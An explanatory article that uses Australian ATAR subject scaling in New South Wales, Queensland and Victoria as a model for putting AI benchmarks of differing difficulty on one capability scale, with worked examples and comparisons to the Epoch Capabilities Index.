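# Australian subject scaling as a model for putting AI benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale

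## What problem do exam authorities and AI evaluators share?

Australian states use a statistical procedure called subject scaling to rank school leavers who took different subjects. It converts the marks in each subject to a common scale, based on how the same students did in their other subjects. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but different models take different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are far harder than others.

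The following terms apply to both exams and AI benchmarks. A test-taker is a student or an AI model. An item is a single question or task. The raw score is the mark or percentage correct before any adjustment, and the scaled score is the raw score converted to the common scale. The test population is the set of test-takers whose results are used to build that scale.

### Why anyone wants a single ranking

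Until 1964, Australian universities had little need to rank applicants. In New South Wales, a student who passed five subjects, including English, could enrol in any university course as long as someone paid the fees. High failure rates then led the universities to limit places, starting with medicine at the University of Sydney, and they decided to give those places to the highest-ranked applicants. *Calculating the Australian Tertiary Admission Rank in New South Wales* (2015), a technical report by the state's Universities Admissions Centre (UAC), describes this history.

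Australian universities now select school leavers using the Australian Tertiary Admission Rank (ATAR), either alone or together with other criteria. The ATAR runs from 0 to 99.95 in steps of 0.05 and gives a student's position rather than a mark. A student with an ATAR of 80.00 would be 20 per cent from the top if everyone of that age in the state had qualified for a rank. Each state calculates its own ATAR. A committee of the universities does this in New South Wales, and the Queensland Tertiary Admissions Centre (QTAC) does it in Queensland. The states agreed on a common name in 2008 because their ranks are on a common scale, but the Universities Admissions Centre (UAC) states that the name does not imply a common method.

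The need to rank AI models is less strict, because no authority has to allot places to them. Still, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmark results guide decisions about deploying models and inform regulation. Researchers also want to measure progress over several years, but a single benchmark rarely stays useful for that long. This problem motivated *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Its method now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale for AI models.

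### Two tables with most cells empty

In New South Wales, only English is compulsory and students choose their other subjects, so a table with a row for every student and a column for every subject would have many empty cells. In 2014, UAC counted 27,535 different combinations of subjects among students who qualified for an ATAR. Only 202 of those combinations had 20 or more students, and 20,008 had exactly one. UAC's *Report on the Scaling of the 2025 NSW Higher School Certificate* gives similar figures, with 27,767 combinations, 20,127 of them taken by a single student. Even the most popular combination (chemistry, physics, advanced English and the two hardest mathematics courses) had only 557 students in the NSW Government's *Common course combinations data* (2026).

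The AI table has models for rows and benchmarks for columns. It is much smaller, and it is also mostly blank.

| Data set | Test-takers | Tests | Results | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 2025 | 60,432 students with an ATAR | 112 courses | about 327,200 | about 5% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 179 models | 38 benchmarks | 1,324 | about 19% |

The average student in the first table has between five and six results, and the average model in the second has seven or eight. The 19% fill rate is somewhat inflated because Ho and colleagues first dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's collection has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separately reconstructed the index on a larger set of benchmarks, with only 6% of cells filled. It counted each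 model once for every setting of thinking effort, which adds rows faster than results.

The missing scores are also not random, because students pick subjects they like or expect to do well in, and AI developers pick which scores to publish. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic fields, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, used to appear in nearly every announcement of a new model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published score on either for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models do best on these two benchmarks. The obvious explanation is that both tests are now too easy for the strongest models, but the same paper cautions that a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to look better. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others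 from independent leaderboards. These sources publish results whether or not they suit the developer, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

### Why a raw average misleads

The simplest way to rank the rows would be to average each test-taker's results on the tests they sat. UAC uses two students, Amy and James, to show what goes wrong with this method. The marks below are those shown on a student's certificate, although scaling starts from raw marks, which the state does not publish. The last column represents 109 students who all took the same five courses in 2025, according to the NSW Government data.

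| Course | Amy | James | 109 other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 77 | | |
| Community and Family Studies | 78 | | |
| Industrial Technology | 79 | | |
| English Standard | 75 | | |
| Health and Physical Education | 73 | | sat |
| Biology | | | sat |
| Chemistry | | 76 | sat |
| English Advanced | | 76 | sat |
| Mathematics Advanced | | 77 | sat |
| German Continuers | | 74 | |
| Physics | | 79 | |

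Amy and James both average 76.4, but her ATAR is 59.70 and his is 76.55. The gap comes from what UAC calls the strength of the competition, because the students in James's courses did much better across all their subjects than the students in Amy's. Ranking students by their average unadjusted marks would place the two equal and reward anyone who moved to courses with weaker candidates.

The same thing happens with AI models. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition, and on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder and reach research level. GPT-5 mini scored 87% on the first and 20% on the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on both, with 58% and 3%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken only the competition papers, its average would be 58%, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's average of 53.5% across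 both benchmarks, and the weaker model would rank first.

A score of 70% on one test therefore cannot be treated as equivalent to 70% on another. In QTAC's *ATAR Report 2025* (2026) for Queensland, a raw 70 converts to 62.70 in Business, 58.12 in Food and Nutrition, and 88.94 in Specialist Mathematics. Comparing students by their rank within each subject does not solve the problem. A raw 70 is at the 25th percentile in both Specialist Mathematics and Agricultural Science, so about three quarters of candidates in each did at least as well, but in Agricultural Science it converts to only 43.21.

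Those figures assume that QTAC's method is sound. Percentages on different benchmarks are not directly comparable even without a scaling method, because the lowest and highest realistic scores differ between benchmarks. Random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question and close to nothing on a test that asks for a written answer. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath's first version, which puts the highest attainable score at about 57%. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores before using them, so that guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable result as 1. This aligns the end points but does not adjust for differences in difficulty.

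### Shared test-takers and shared items

Linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another. Its strictest form, equating, makes the scores interchangeable, though many authors also call looser links equating. Any link needs something the two tests have in common, which can be one of two things.

A common-person link connects two tests through the people who sat both. If one class averages 80% on test A and 50% on test B, B is harder for that class, and a 50 on B is worth roughly an 80 on A.

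A common-item link connects two tests through the items they share. If two classes sit different papers with ten questions in common, and one class gets nine of the ten right while the other gets six, the first class is stronger, whatever the totals on the two papers.

New South Wales uses both shared students and shared questions to link its exams. Amy and James never sat the same paper, but the 109 students in the table took Amy's physical education course alongside James's chemistry, English and mathematics. Their results help in comparing a mark in one course with a mark in another. In 2025 the English Standard and English Advanced papers shared questions worth 31 marks out of 100, and the state's exam authority uses these to put the rest of both papers on one raw scale. The Mathematics Standard 2 and Mathematics Advanced papers also shared seven questions, worth 20 marks in total, but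 UAC reports that nobody uses them for linking. The state treats the mathematics courses as separate subjects and links them through students.

Test specialists tend to prefer linking tests through shared items, which a tutorial for Winsteps, a program for analysing test data, rates as the best method. Shared test-takers can also link tests, at least in favourable conditions. *Common-person equating with the Rasch model* linked 14 forms of a reading test that had no items in common. It used two procedures, one based on item difficulty and the other on reader ability, and their results agreed for practical purposes. But all 14 forms tested reading. Chemistry and physical education draw on different abilities, so a student's result in one is weaker evidence about the other.

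AI benchmarks seldom share items, so they have to be linked through the models that take them. Epoch AI therefore infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have also taken other benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, just as Amy and James can be compared without having sat the same exam. According to *Equitable Test Equating*, some network of common test-takers or common items must connect all the tests. If the table of scores split into two blocks with no models or items in common, no calculation could put both blocks on one scale.

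### The curve that relates ability to score

Overlap shows which of two tests is harder. To turn that into numbers, an evaluator also needs a rule for how scores rise with ability. A straight line will not do, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. It is also a standard choice in item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Applied to a whole benchmark, it reads:

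expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and e is the constant 2.718 (rounded). The slope, a, sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, each of the next four units of capability adds less to the score than the one before, raising it to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%, so the gain falls from 23 percentage points for the first unit to three for the fourth.

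Benchmarks can't separate models well at the flat ends of the curve. A bad model and a terrible one both score near zero, and Epoch AI points out that a really good model and an extremely good one are equally hard to tell apart near 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues took the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and compared the gap between first and fifth with the margin of error. They found that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the maximum and a better model could still score clearly higher.

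School exams can saturate too. In 2025, at least a tenth of the 159 students in Queensland's Music Extension (Composition) got full marks. QTAC gave them all the same scaled result, 84.85, so the results don't show any differences in skill among them.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. UAC used this comparison to reassure students when New South Wales replaced its earlier admission index with the ATAR. The zero point and unit of an ability scale are arbitrary in the same way. Capability and difficulty appear in the formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Evaluators therefore cannot determine the zero point or the size of a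 unit from the results in the table.

Someone has to choose an anchor, the thing held fixed so that the scale keeps its zero point and unit. Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 at its high setting then scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixed two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice affects how to interpret the error margins. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them.

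On such a scale, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more capable. GPT-5 mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 29 percentage points on the competition papers and by 17 on FrontierMath. In the Epoch AI data, the two models are 4.9 index points apart, about a quarter of the distance between the anchors.

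## How does Australian scaling put different subjects on one scale?

To convert chemistry marks fairly, a state has to know how strong the chemistry students are, which it judges from their marks in physics, English and their other subjects. Those marks need converting too, and their conversion depends partly on the chemistry marks, so the problem is circular. New South Wales handles this by solving simultaneous equations for its courses together. Queensland starts from a rough guess and corrects it repeatedly until the students' ranks settle. Victoria also scales each subject by how its students did in their other subjects, but adds special rules for mathematics and languages.

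### What goes into the New South Wales calculation

The state's exam board used to calculate the total that universities used to rank applicants. In 1984 it decided to stop, and the University of Sydney wrote its own algorithm, modelled on the board's for continuity. A committee of the universities took over in 1991. The history and the method are both in UAC's 2015 report, and the steps UAC describes for the 2025 results are nearly the same.

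For each student in a course, the committee receives a raw exam mark and a school assessment mark. Some schools mark more generously than others, so the exam authority first adjusts each school's assessments using its students' exam marks. The student's raw mark is the average of the exam mark and the adjusted assessment. UAC gives all marks per unit, out of 50. Most courses count as two units, so 40 per unit equals 80 out of 100.

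Scaling uses students' raw marks rather than the marks on their certificates, which the exam authority aligns to published standards. When the 2001 reforms introduced aligned marks, the committee chose to keep using raw marks because alignment can hide differences between students that the examiners found. In History Extension in 2025, for example, students with a certificate mark of 47 out of 50 ranged from the 87th to the 96th percentile on raw marks.

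The committee then rescales the raw marks so that every course has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12. (The standard deviation measures how far marks typically lie from the mean.)

standardised mark = 25 + 12 × (raw mark − course mean) / course standard deviation

Suppose the raw marks in one course have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6, and those in another have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. A 36 in the first course and a 28 in the second both become 37. A hard paper or a severe marker therefore doesn't disadvantage students. But the formula also gives the average student in every course 25, however strong or weak the candidates were. This removes real differences between the groups, which the committee then has to restore.

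### Setting the mean of each course

It does so with one rule: the scaled mean of a course must equal the average achievement of its students. A student's achievement is the average of their scaled marks in all the courses they completed. In symbols, for a student s and a course k:

A(s) = average of the scaled marks of student s over all their courses

M(k) = average of A(s) over all students in course k

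Each standard course has one such equation. A student's scaled marks depend on the scaled means of their courses, so the scaled means appear on both sides and the committee has to solve the equations together. The calculation includes everyone who completed at least one eligible course (77,693 students in 2025), not just those who qualified for an ATAR (60,432).

Four students and three tests are enough to show how this works.

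| Student | Easy | Middle | Hard | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | | 50 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | | 65 |
| R | | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| S | | 70 | 80 | 75 |

The raw means are 70 on Easy, 55 on Middle and 70 on Hard. Let e, m and h be the unknown scaled means. To keep the arithmetic short, this example keeps each student as far above or below a test's mean as they were on raw marks. P was 10 below the mean on Easy and 15 below it on Middle, so P's scaled marks are e − 10 and m − 15. Q's are e + 10 and m − 5.

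The scaled mean of Easy has to equal the average achievement of P and Q. Each of them has two marks, so this is the average of four marks:

e = [(e − 10) + (m − 15) + (e + 10) + (m − 5)] / 4 = (2e + 2m − 20) / 4

This simplifies to e = m − 10. The same steps for R and S on Hard give h = m + 10. The equation for Middle, m = (e + h) / 2, follows from the other two. The equations fix only the distances between the tests, so someone has to choose the anchor. If Middle keeps its raw mean of 55, then e = 45 and h = 65.

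| Student | Easy, scaled | Middle, scaled | Hard, scaled | Scaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 35 | 40 | | 37.5 |
| Q | 55 | 50 | | 52.5 |
| R | | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| S | | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |

After scaling, an 80 on Easy and a 60 on Hard both become 55. Q was ahead of R on raw averages, 65 to 60, but is behind after scaling. That agrees with the only test they both took, on which R scored 60 and Q scored 50. Nobody took both Easy and Hard, so the comparison between those two tests depends entirely on scores from Middle.

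A test's own marks count towards its students' achievement, and so towards the test's own scaled mean, but this makes no difference in this example. P and Q averaged 45 on Middle, which is exactly the scaled mean of Easy. Whenever all students take the same number of courses, a course's own contribution cancels, and its scaled mean equals its students' average in their other courses. In New South Wales, students take different numbers of courses, so the match is only approximate.

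The example simplifies the real method by leaving each test's spread unchanged. The committee standardises the spreads at the start and later gives each course a new spread.

In the 2025 results, the average scaled mark across all candidates was about 25, and the averages for individual courses were well above or below it.

| Course | Students | Scaled mean | Highest scaled mark | Scaled mark at the 90th percentile |
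|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Extension 2 | 3,844 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Chemistry | 10,369 | 32.0 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| Biology | 20,710 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Community and Family Studies | 9,838 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 33.3 |
| Mathematics Standard 1 | 3,737 | 13.9 | 36.0 | 27.7 |

A student who beat 90% of the candidates in Community and Family Studies got a scaled mark of 33.3, slightly less than the middle chemistry student's 33.9. Differences in the courses' scaled means also explain the gap between Amy and James, whose certificate marks had the same average. The scaled means of Amy's five courses average 19.7, and those of James's courses average 32.3.

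The committee recalculates scaled means every year, so no course has a permanently high or low one. A course's scaled mean changes with the students who take it. In Aboriginal Studies, 11.0% of students had certificate marks below 25 per unit in 2025, up from 5.3% the year before, so the group did worse against the published standards. The share with scaled marks below 25 barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.0%, because the students' results across all their courses were similar to the year before.

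### Spread, maximum and individual marks

The scaled marks in a course have the same standard deviation as its students' overall achievement. They therefore spread out more when the students range from weak to very strong than when they are about equally strong, since coming top of an evenly matched group only means beating students of similar strength.

The spread of a subject's scaled marks can matter as much as their mean. In 2025, Chinese Extension had a scaled mean of 37.3, while Music 2, a course for experienced musicians, had a mean of 34.1. But Music 2 had a larger standard deviation, 8.5 compared with 5.4, so a student at its 90th percentile received a slightly higher scaled mark than one at the same percentile in Chinese Extension, 44.9 compared with 44.4.

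The committee then sets a maximum for each course. The 2014 formula was:

maximum scaled mark = scaled mean + 2.48 × scaled standard deviation, or 50 if that is smaller

A course with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 would have a maximum of 44.8. With a mean of 30 and the same standard deviation, the formula gives 54.8, so the maximum is capped at 50. Every year, the committee recalculates the number by which the standard deviation is multiplied so that the maximum for English, the one compulsory subject, is exactly 50. This multiplier was between 2.47 and 2.49 in the six years up to 2014, and 2.46 in 2025. The calculation treats the English Studies, Standard and Advanced courses as one course because shared questions have already put their raw marks on one scale.

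The maximum took effect with the 2001 results, after complaints that schools were steering able students into very easy courses to raise their rank. If the top mark in every course were 50, a strong student could choose a course with weak competition, come first and get 50. Under the formula, the best candidate in Mathematics Standard 1 in 2025 got 36.0. UAC treats this as fair because the limit depends on the quality of the whole group, but an outstanding student in a weak group cannot score above that limit, however well they do in the exam.

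In the last step, the committee converts individual marks using a curve that gives each course the right mean and standard deviation and keeps every mark between 0 and 50. A straight-line conversion would also give the right mean and standard deviation, but it could push marks out of range. For example, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 10, a student two standard deviations above the mean would get 52 out of 50. If the best student's mark is below the course's permitted maximum after the conversion, the committee stretches the marks until the top one reaches it. This leaves the mean unchanged and slightly increases the spread. The curve does not work well for some very small courses, so the committee uses other conversions for them. None of these steps changes the order of students within a course.

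A student's total is out of 500 and consists of their best two units of English and best eight other units. The state then converts the total to an ATAR. In UAC's example, Liam and Kellie were each exactly in the middle of all five of their courses, but the average scaled mean was 21.9 for Liam's courses and 31.3 for Kellie's. Liam's total was about 213, which gave him an ATAR of 60.00, and Kellie's was about 314, which gave her an ATAR of 80.00.

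A student who ranks high enough in a course with a low scaled mean can still get a higher scaled mark than a student in a course with a higher mean. In 2025, the scaled mean was 18.9 in Food Technology and 27.7 in Korean Beginners. But a student at the 99th percentile in Food Technology got 43.3, while a student at the 90th percentile in Korean Beginners got 42.8.

### Extension courses

Extension courses add harder material to a standard course, and their students normally take the standard course too. The committee leaves extension courses out of the simultaneous equations and gives each one the mean and standard deviation that its students achieved in the standard course. This is a common-person link, meaning that the same students take both courses. Because both courses are in one subject, the two results being compared draw on much the same knowledge.

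| Extension course | Course used to place it |
|---|---|
| English Extension 1 and 2 | English Advanced |
| Mathematics Extension 1 | Mathematics Advanced |
| Mathematics Extension 2 | Mathematics Extension 1 |
| History Extension | Modern History and Ancient History |
| Science Extension | Biology, Chemistry, Physics, Earth and Environmental Science, Investigating Science |

History Extension students may come from either history course, so the committee calculates separate means for those who took Modern History and those who took Ancient History, then averages the two, weighting each by its number of students. It does the same for the five sciences.

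Extension 2 students do not sit the Mathematics Advanced paper, so the two courses have to be linked through Extension 1. In 2025, 16,809 students took Mathematics Advanced, with a scaled mean of 31.9. The 11,521 who took no extension course had a mean of 29.4, so the other 5,288, who connect Advanced to Extension 1, must have averaged about 37. Extension 1 as a whole had a higher mean, 39.7, because it also includes the stronger Extension 2 students. Any error in placing Extension 1 on the scale passes on to Extension 2.

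Some extension courses have so little spread that the usual formula would set a low maximum. In 2014 the committee therefore calculated the maximum with a standard deviation of 6 whenever the actual standard deviation was small. For a course with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 5, this would raise the maximum from 46.4 to 48.9.

Until 2000 the exam board linked the extension-level courses itself, using equipercentile equating. The board took the students who had sat both papers and matched marks that had the same rank within that group. If a tenth of them scored above 45 on the harder paper and a tenth scored above 48 on the easier one, a 45 on the harder paper counted as a 48.

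### Queensland's loop

Simultaneous equations can also be solved by guessing and repeatedly correcting the guess. In the four-student example, if all three scaled means start at 55, averaging each student's marks and then averaging those results over each test's students gives 50 for Easy and 60 for Hard. A second round gives 47.5 and 62.5, and a third gives 46.25 and 63.75. Each round halves the remaining error, so the values approach 45 and 65.

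Queensland scales subjects this way, but with ranks instead of marks. QTAC's *Calculating the ATAR in Queensland* (2022) gives the full algorithm, which alternates between calculating a scaled result for every possible raw result in every subject and calculating a polyrank for every student. A polyrank is the average of a student's scaled results.

1. **Start with percentile ranks.** The initial scaled result for a raw result is the share of the subject's students who did worse, plus half of those who got the same result. In a subject with 200 students, if 100 scored below 70 and 10 scored exactly 70, a raw 70 starts at (100 + 5) / 200 = 0.525.

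2. **Calculate polyranks.** Average each student's scaled results.

3. **Rank the students.** Put all N students in order of polyrank, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, and divide each student's place by N. This gives a percentile rank, p.

4. **Fit a line for each subject.** Among the students who took the subject, find the straight line that best predicts the logit of p from the raw result:

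   ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b₀ + b₁ × raw result

5. **Update the scaled results.** Read the value v from the line for each raw result, and convert it back to a number between 0 and 1 with e^v / (1 + e^v).

6. **Repeat from step 2** until the largest change in any student's percentile rank falls below a set tolerance.

The logit stretches the two ends of the percentile scale. A percentile rank of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 has a logit of 2.2 and 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. This lets QTAC fit a straight line without predicting a rank below 0 or above 1. When the logits are converted back to percentile ranks, the line becomes the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks, but with the axes swapped. QTAC's curve runs from a raw result to a place among all students.

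Step 3 also anchors the scale. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so repeated averaging alone would draw all the students towards the middle. Ranking them again in each round spreads them back over the whole scale from 0 to 1. The general idea is much older than the ATAR. QTAC traces it to "reciprocal averages scaling", which Horst described in 1935.

The same four students can go through this loop if we subtract half a place from each student's place before dividing by N. Otherwise the top student's result would be exactly 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite.

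| Polyrank | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.813 |
| After one round | 0.147 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.853 |
| After two rounds | 0.127 | 0.361 | 0.639 | 0.873 |

At the start Q is ahead of R, because Q came top on Easy and R came bottom on Hard. After one round R is ahead, and the order doesn't change again. The loop and the equations produce the same ranking but give the marks different values. The equations gave an 80 on Easy and a 60 on Hard the same value, while the loop settles on 0.375 and 0.625. With only two students per test, the fitted line passes through both points exactly, so each scaled result copies one student's rank. A real subject has hundreds or thousands of students around the line, so no single student has much influence on it.

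### The Queensland results for 2025

According to QTAC, the 2025 calculation covered 59,919 students and 287,584 results. Only about half of the students were eligible for an ATAR, but QTAC also counts the others when it works out how strong each subject's candidates are.

Specialist Mathematics and Dance make a convenient comparison because the median raw result was 82 in both. It scaled to 95.27 in Specialist Mathematics and 56.35 in Dance. (QTAC multiplies the final scaled results by 100.) The published percentiles are enough to recover the two fitted lines, at least approximately:

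Specialist Mathematics: v = −3.28 + 0.0766 × raw result

Dance: v = −4.30 + 0.0556 × raw result

The Dance line is lower and flatter than the Specialist Mathematics line. Full marks in Dance scaled to 77.83, about what the Specialist Mathematics line gives for a raw 59. Raw results were about equally spread out in the two subjects, so the Dance line may be flatter because the Dance students were more alike in overall achievement, or because their Dance results were a poorer guide to it. The published percentiles don't show which explanation is right.

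In Queensland, a weak connection between students' results in a subject and their results in other subjects flattens the line and pulls the subject's best students towards the middle. But in New South Wales, the spread of a course depends on how much its students differ overall, whether or not the students who do best in the course also do best elsewhere.

QTAC ran 40 rounds to get the 2025 results. In its chart of an example run, the largest change in any student's polyrank fell from 45 to less than 1 in about 15 rounds, despite rising from 7.0 to 9.6 partway through. According to QTAC's technical document, the change usually reaches zero, but in this run it cycled through the same five small values from about the twentieth round, none of them above 0.06. Students move by whole places, so a few can presumably keep swapping indefinitely. Changes that small hardly matter for university entry,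 but the final order can depend slightly on the round at which QTAC stops.

Some Queensland results are not marks out of 100. Applied subjects, which are more practical, have grades from A to E, and QTAC enters these as 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. An A scaled to 72.49 in Religion and Ethics but 38.90 in Essential English. Vocational qualifications have no grades, so there is no line to fit. Instead, QTAC gives everyone who completed a given level that group's average percentile rank, which in 2025 was 38.00 for a Certificate III and 58.72 for a Diploma, so an excellent diploma student gets the same scaled result as one who barely finished. When a subject has too few students for reliable scaling, QTAC groups it with similar subjects.

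### Victoria's special rules

Victoria's exam authority reports a study score from 0 to 50 for each subject, with an average of 30. The Victorian Tertiary Admissions Centre (VTAC) then scales these scores. According to VTAC's *What is the ATAR?*, the centre measures the competition in a subject by how well its students did in all their other subjects. Scores in the subject go up if those students did better than average elsewhere and down if they did worse. In principle this is the New South Wales rule, except that the average leaves out the subject itself.

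VTAC's *ATAR and Scaling 2026* lists two exceptions to the usual scaling. One is for mathematics, which has four subjects in a clear order of difficulty: Foundation, General, Mathematical Methods and Specialist. VTAC scales these against all other subjects as usual, and also against each other, then gives each one the higher of the two results. This is meant to protect students who choose harder mathematics, but it can only raise scores.

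Languages are the other exception. To encourage students to learn them, government policy adds five points to the average scaled score of every language. A student with a study score near 30 gets about the full five points, and students further from 30 get less. The addition doesn't depend on how strong the group taking the language is, so a scaled language score in Victoria partly measures achievement and partly rewards students for taking the subject.

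VTAC's example of a student named Omori shows how much the conversions differ. His 2023 study scores of 17 in English, Physics and Specialist Mathematics scaled to 14.07, 17.30 and 23.59 respectively. His 28 in Chinese as a second language became 39.20. The language policy accounts for at most about five of those 11.2 extra points. Scaling raised four of his six scores, but three of those had started at 17 or 18, and his ATAR was 57.15. Another student in the guide, Valerie, had five of her six scores scaled down and still received an ATAR of 95.65.

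## What does an equal scaled mark mean, and is it fair?

Suppose one student in New South Wales has a scaled mark of 35 in chemistry and another has 35 in Design and Technology. Officially, the two marks are equivalent if the students would have held the same position had both courses had the same candidates. UAC's *5 facts about scaling* (2018) describes the algorithm as estimating what each student's marks would have been if everyone had taken every course and all courses had the same distribution of marks. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because no student takes all 112 courses, so whether scaling is fair depends on the assumptions behind it.

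### Position, mastery and demand

An equal scaled mark does not mean that two students have mastered their subjects equally well. Certificate marks come closer to measuring mastery, since the exam authority awards them against published standards for each course. But UAC's *ATAR essentials* tells students to compare those marks only within the same course. In 2025 the students at the 90th percentile in chemistry, Studies of Religion II and Design and Technology each had a certificate mark of 45 out of 50. The coaching company Matrix Education lists UAC's scaled marks for the three students as 43.6, 40.5 and 37.1 respectively. Each 45 describes what a student can do in one course, and the courses have no common content on which to compare the three students.

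Standardising cancels out the effect of a hard paper, so an equal scaled mark doesn't mean that the exam questions were equally demanding. A change in who takes a course, however, does move its scaled mean.

This is why UAC says that scaling reflects the strength of the competition in a course and not its perceived difficulty. That is right if difficulty means how hard the exam paper is or how strictly it is marked. But scaling does rank courses by difficulty in another sense, because reaching the middle of the chemistry group takes more overall achievement than reaching the middle of the Design and Technology group.

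Researchers in England use "difficulty" in much this way, calling a subject hard if students get lower grades in it than they, or similar students, get in other subjects. English grades can also differ because grading is more severe in some subjects, an effect that New South Wales removes by standardising. But both countries compare students' results in one subject with the same students' results in other subjects, so the English research is also relevant to Australian scaling.

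UAC's principle of fairness is that choosing one combination of courses over another should neither help nor harm a student. This requires that students try equally hard in all their subjects, that their results all reflect the same general achievement, and that students who did not take a subject would have done as well in it as their other results predict.

### Do students try equally hard in every subject?

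If all the students in a New South Wales course are equally lazy in it, the course's scaled mean hardly falls, because standardising removes the effect of their low raw mean. It does fall if they neglect their other subjects. For example, if art students spend most of their time on a major project and little on English and mathematics, their poor marks in other subjects make them appear to be a weaker group, which lowers everyone's scaled marks in art. Students can also have a reason to neglect a course, since only their best ten units count towards the ATAR. Every completed course still enters the scaling calculation.

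England's A levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18, offer some evidence on effort. Kelly's method, which Scotland also uses, finds how much to add to or subtract from the grades in each subject so that students average the same in it as in their other subjects. For 33 A levels set by the exam board OCR in 2011, the method ranked Critical Thinking and General Studies second and third in difficulty, behind Further Mathematics but ahead of physics and chemistry. Students probably prepared less seriously for General Studies, which seems unlikely to be harder than physics. Critical Thinking may have had little teaching time.

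In *Inter-subject comparability in A level sciences and modern foreign languages* (2018), England's exam regulator, Ofqual, warned that statistical comparisons do not account for differences in motivation or teaching. It considered this a particular problem at A level, where students choose their subjects for many reasons.

### Does one general achievement underlie all subjects?

Averaging a student's marks in chemistry, French and art makes sense only if all three are evidence of the same thing. *Subject difficulty* (Bramley, 2011) examines this assumption for item response theory (IRT), which some researchers apply to whole subjects by treating each subject as if it were one item in a large test. The paper is conceptual and describes three weaknesses in this analogy.

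Nobody designed the subjects to measure one ability. Test developers write the items in a mathematics test to a specification and check that they belong together. England had about 80 A levels, including Accounting, Latin, Music and Physical Education. A researcher can call whatever these subjects have in common "general academic ability", but then has to explain what that is, even if the statistical model fits the data well.

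The second is that A level students pick their subjects, whereas test-takers in most uses of IRT don't pick their items. The third is that each student has few results. A test might have 60 items, while a student might take three to five A levels. Bramley considers this less of a problem for estimating subject difficulty than for estimating one person's ability. Australian states estimate both, using five or six results for a typical student, although each result summarises a whole course.

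Bramley uses invented numbers to show how the assumption of a single ability can fail. In the example, the difficulty gap between two subjects is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the number of students who got an A in only the first subject and the number who got an A in only the second.

| Easier subject | Harder subject | A in the easier only | A in the harder only | Difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
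| Psychology | Biology | 300 | 50 | 1.8 |
| English Literature | Biology | 100 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Psychology | English Literature | 160 | 100 | 0.5 |

If all three subjects lay on one line of difficulty, the gap between psychology and biology would equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, 2.1, but the direct comparison gives 1.8. Bramley suggests drawing the subjects as a triangle whose sides are the gaps. The flatter the triangle, the better a single line describes the subjects. Louis Guttman, who developed a method for testing whether items form a scale, held that "not comparable" can be a valid result, and Bramley adopts this principle. The New South Wales equations cannot give that result, because they produce a scaled mean for every course as long as enough students link the courses.

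Even which of two subjects is harder can depend on the level at which they are compared. Bramley gives an example with ten invented test-takers and two questions worth two marks each. Nine test-takers score at least one mark on the first question, compared with six on the second, but only two get full marks on the first, compared with four on the second. The first question is therefore easier to get at least one mark on but harder to get full marks on.

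Ofqual found something similar in A level Spanish. Students who had earned a B in Spanish at 16 did better on average than comparable students did in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and German in most years. Among students who had earned an A, only physics had a lower average than Spanish in 2016. A single adjustment per subject cannot account for this difference between B and A students. New South Wales partly allows for it by giving each course its own spread, and Queensland by giving each subject its own slope.

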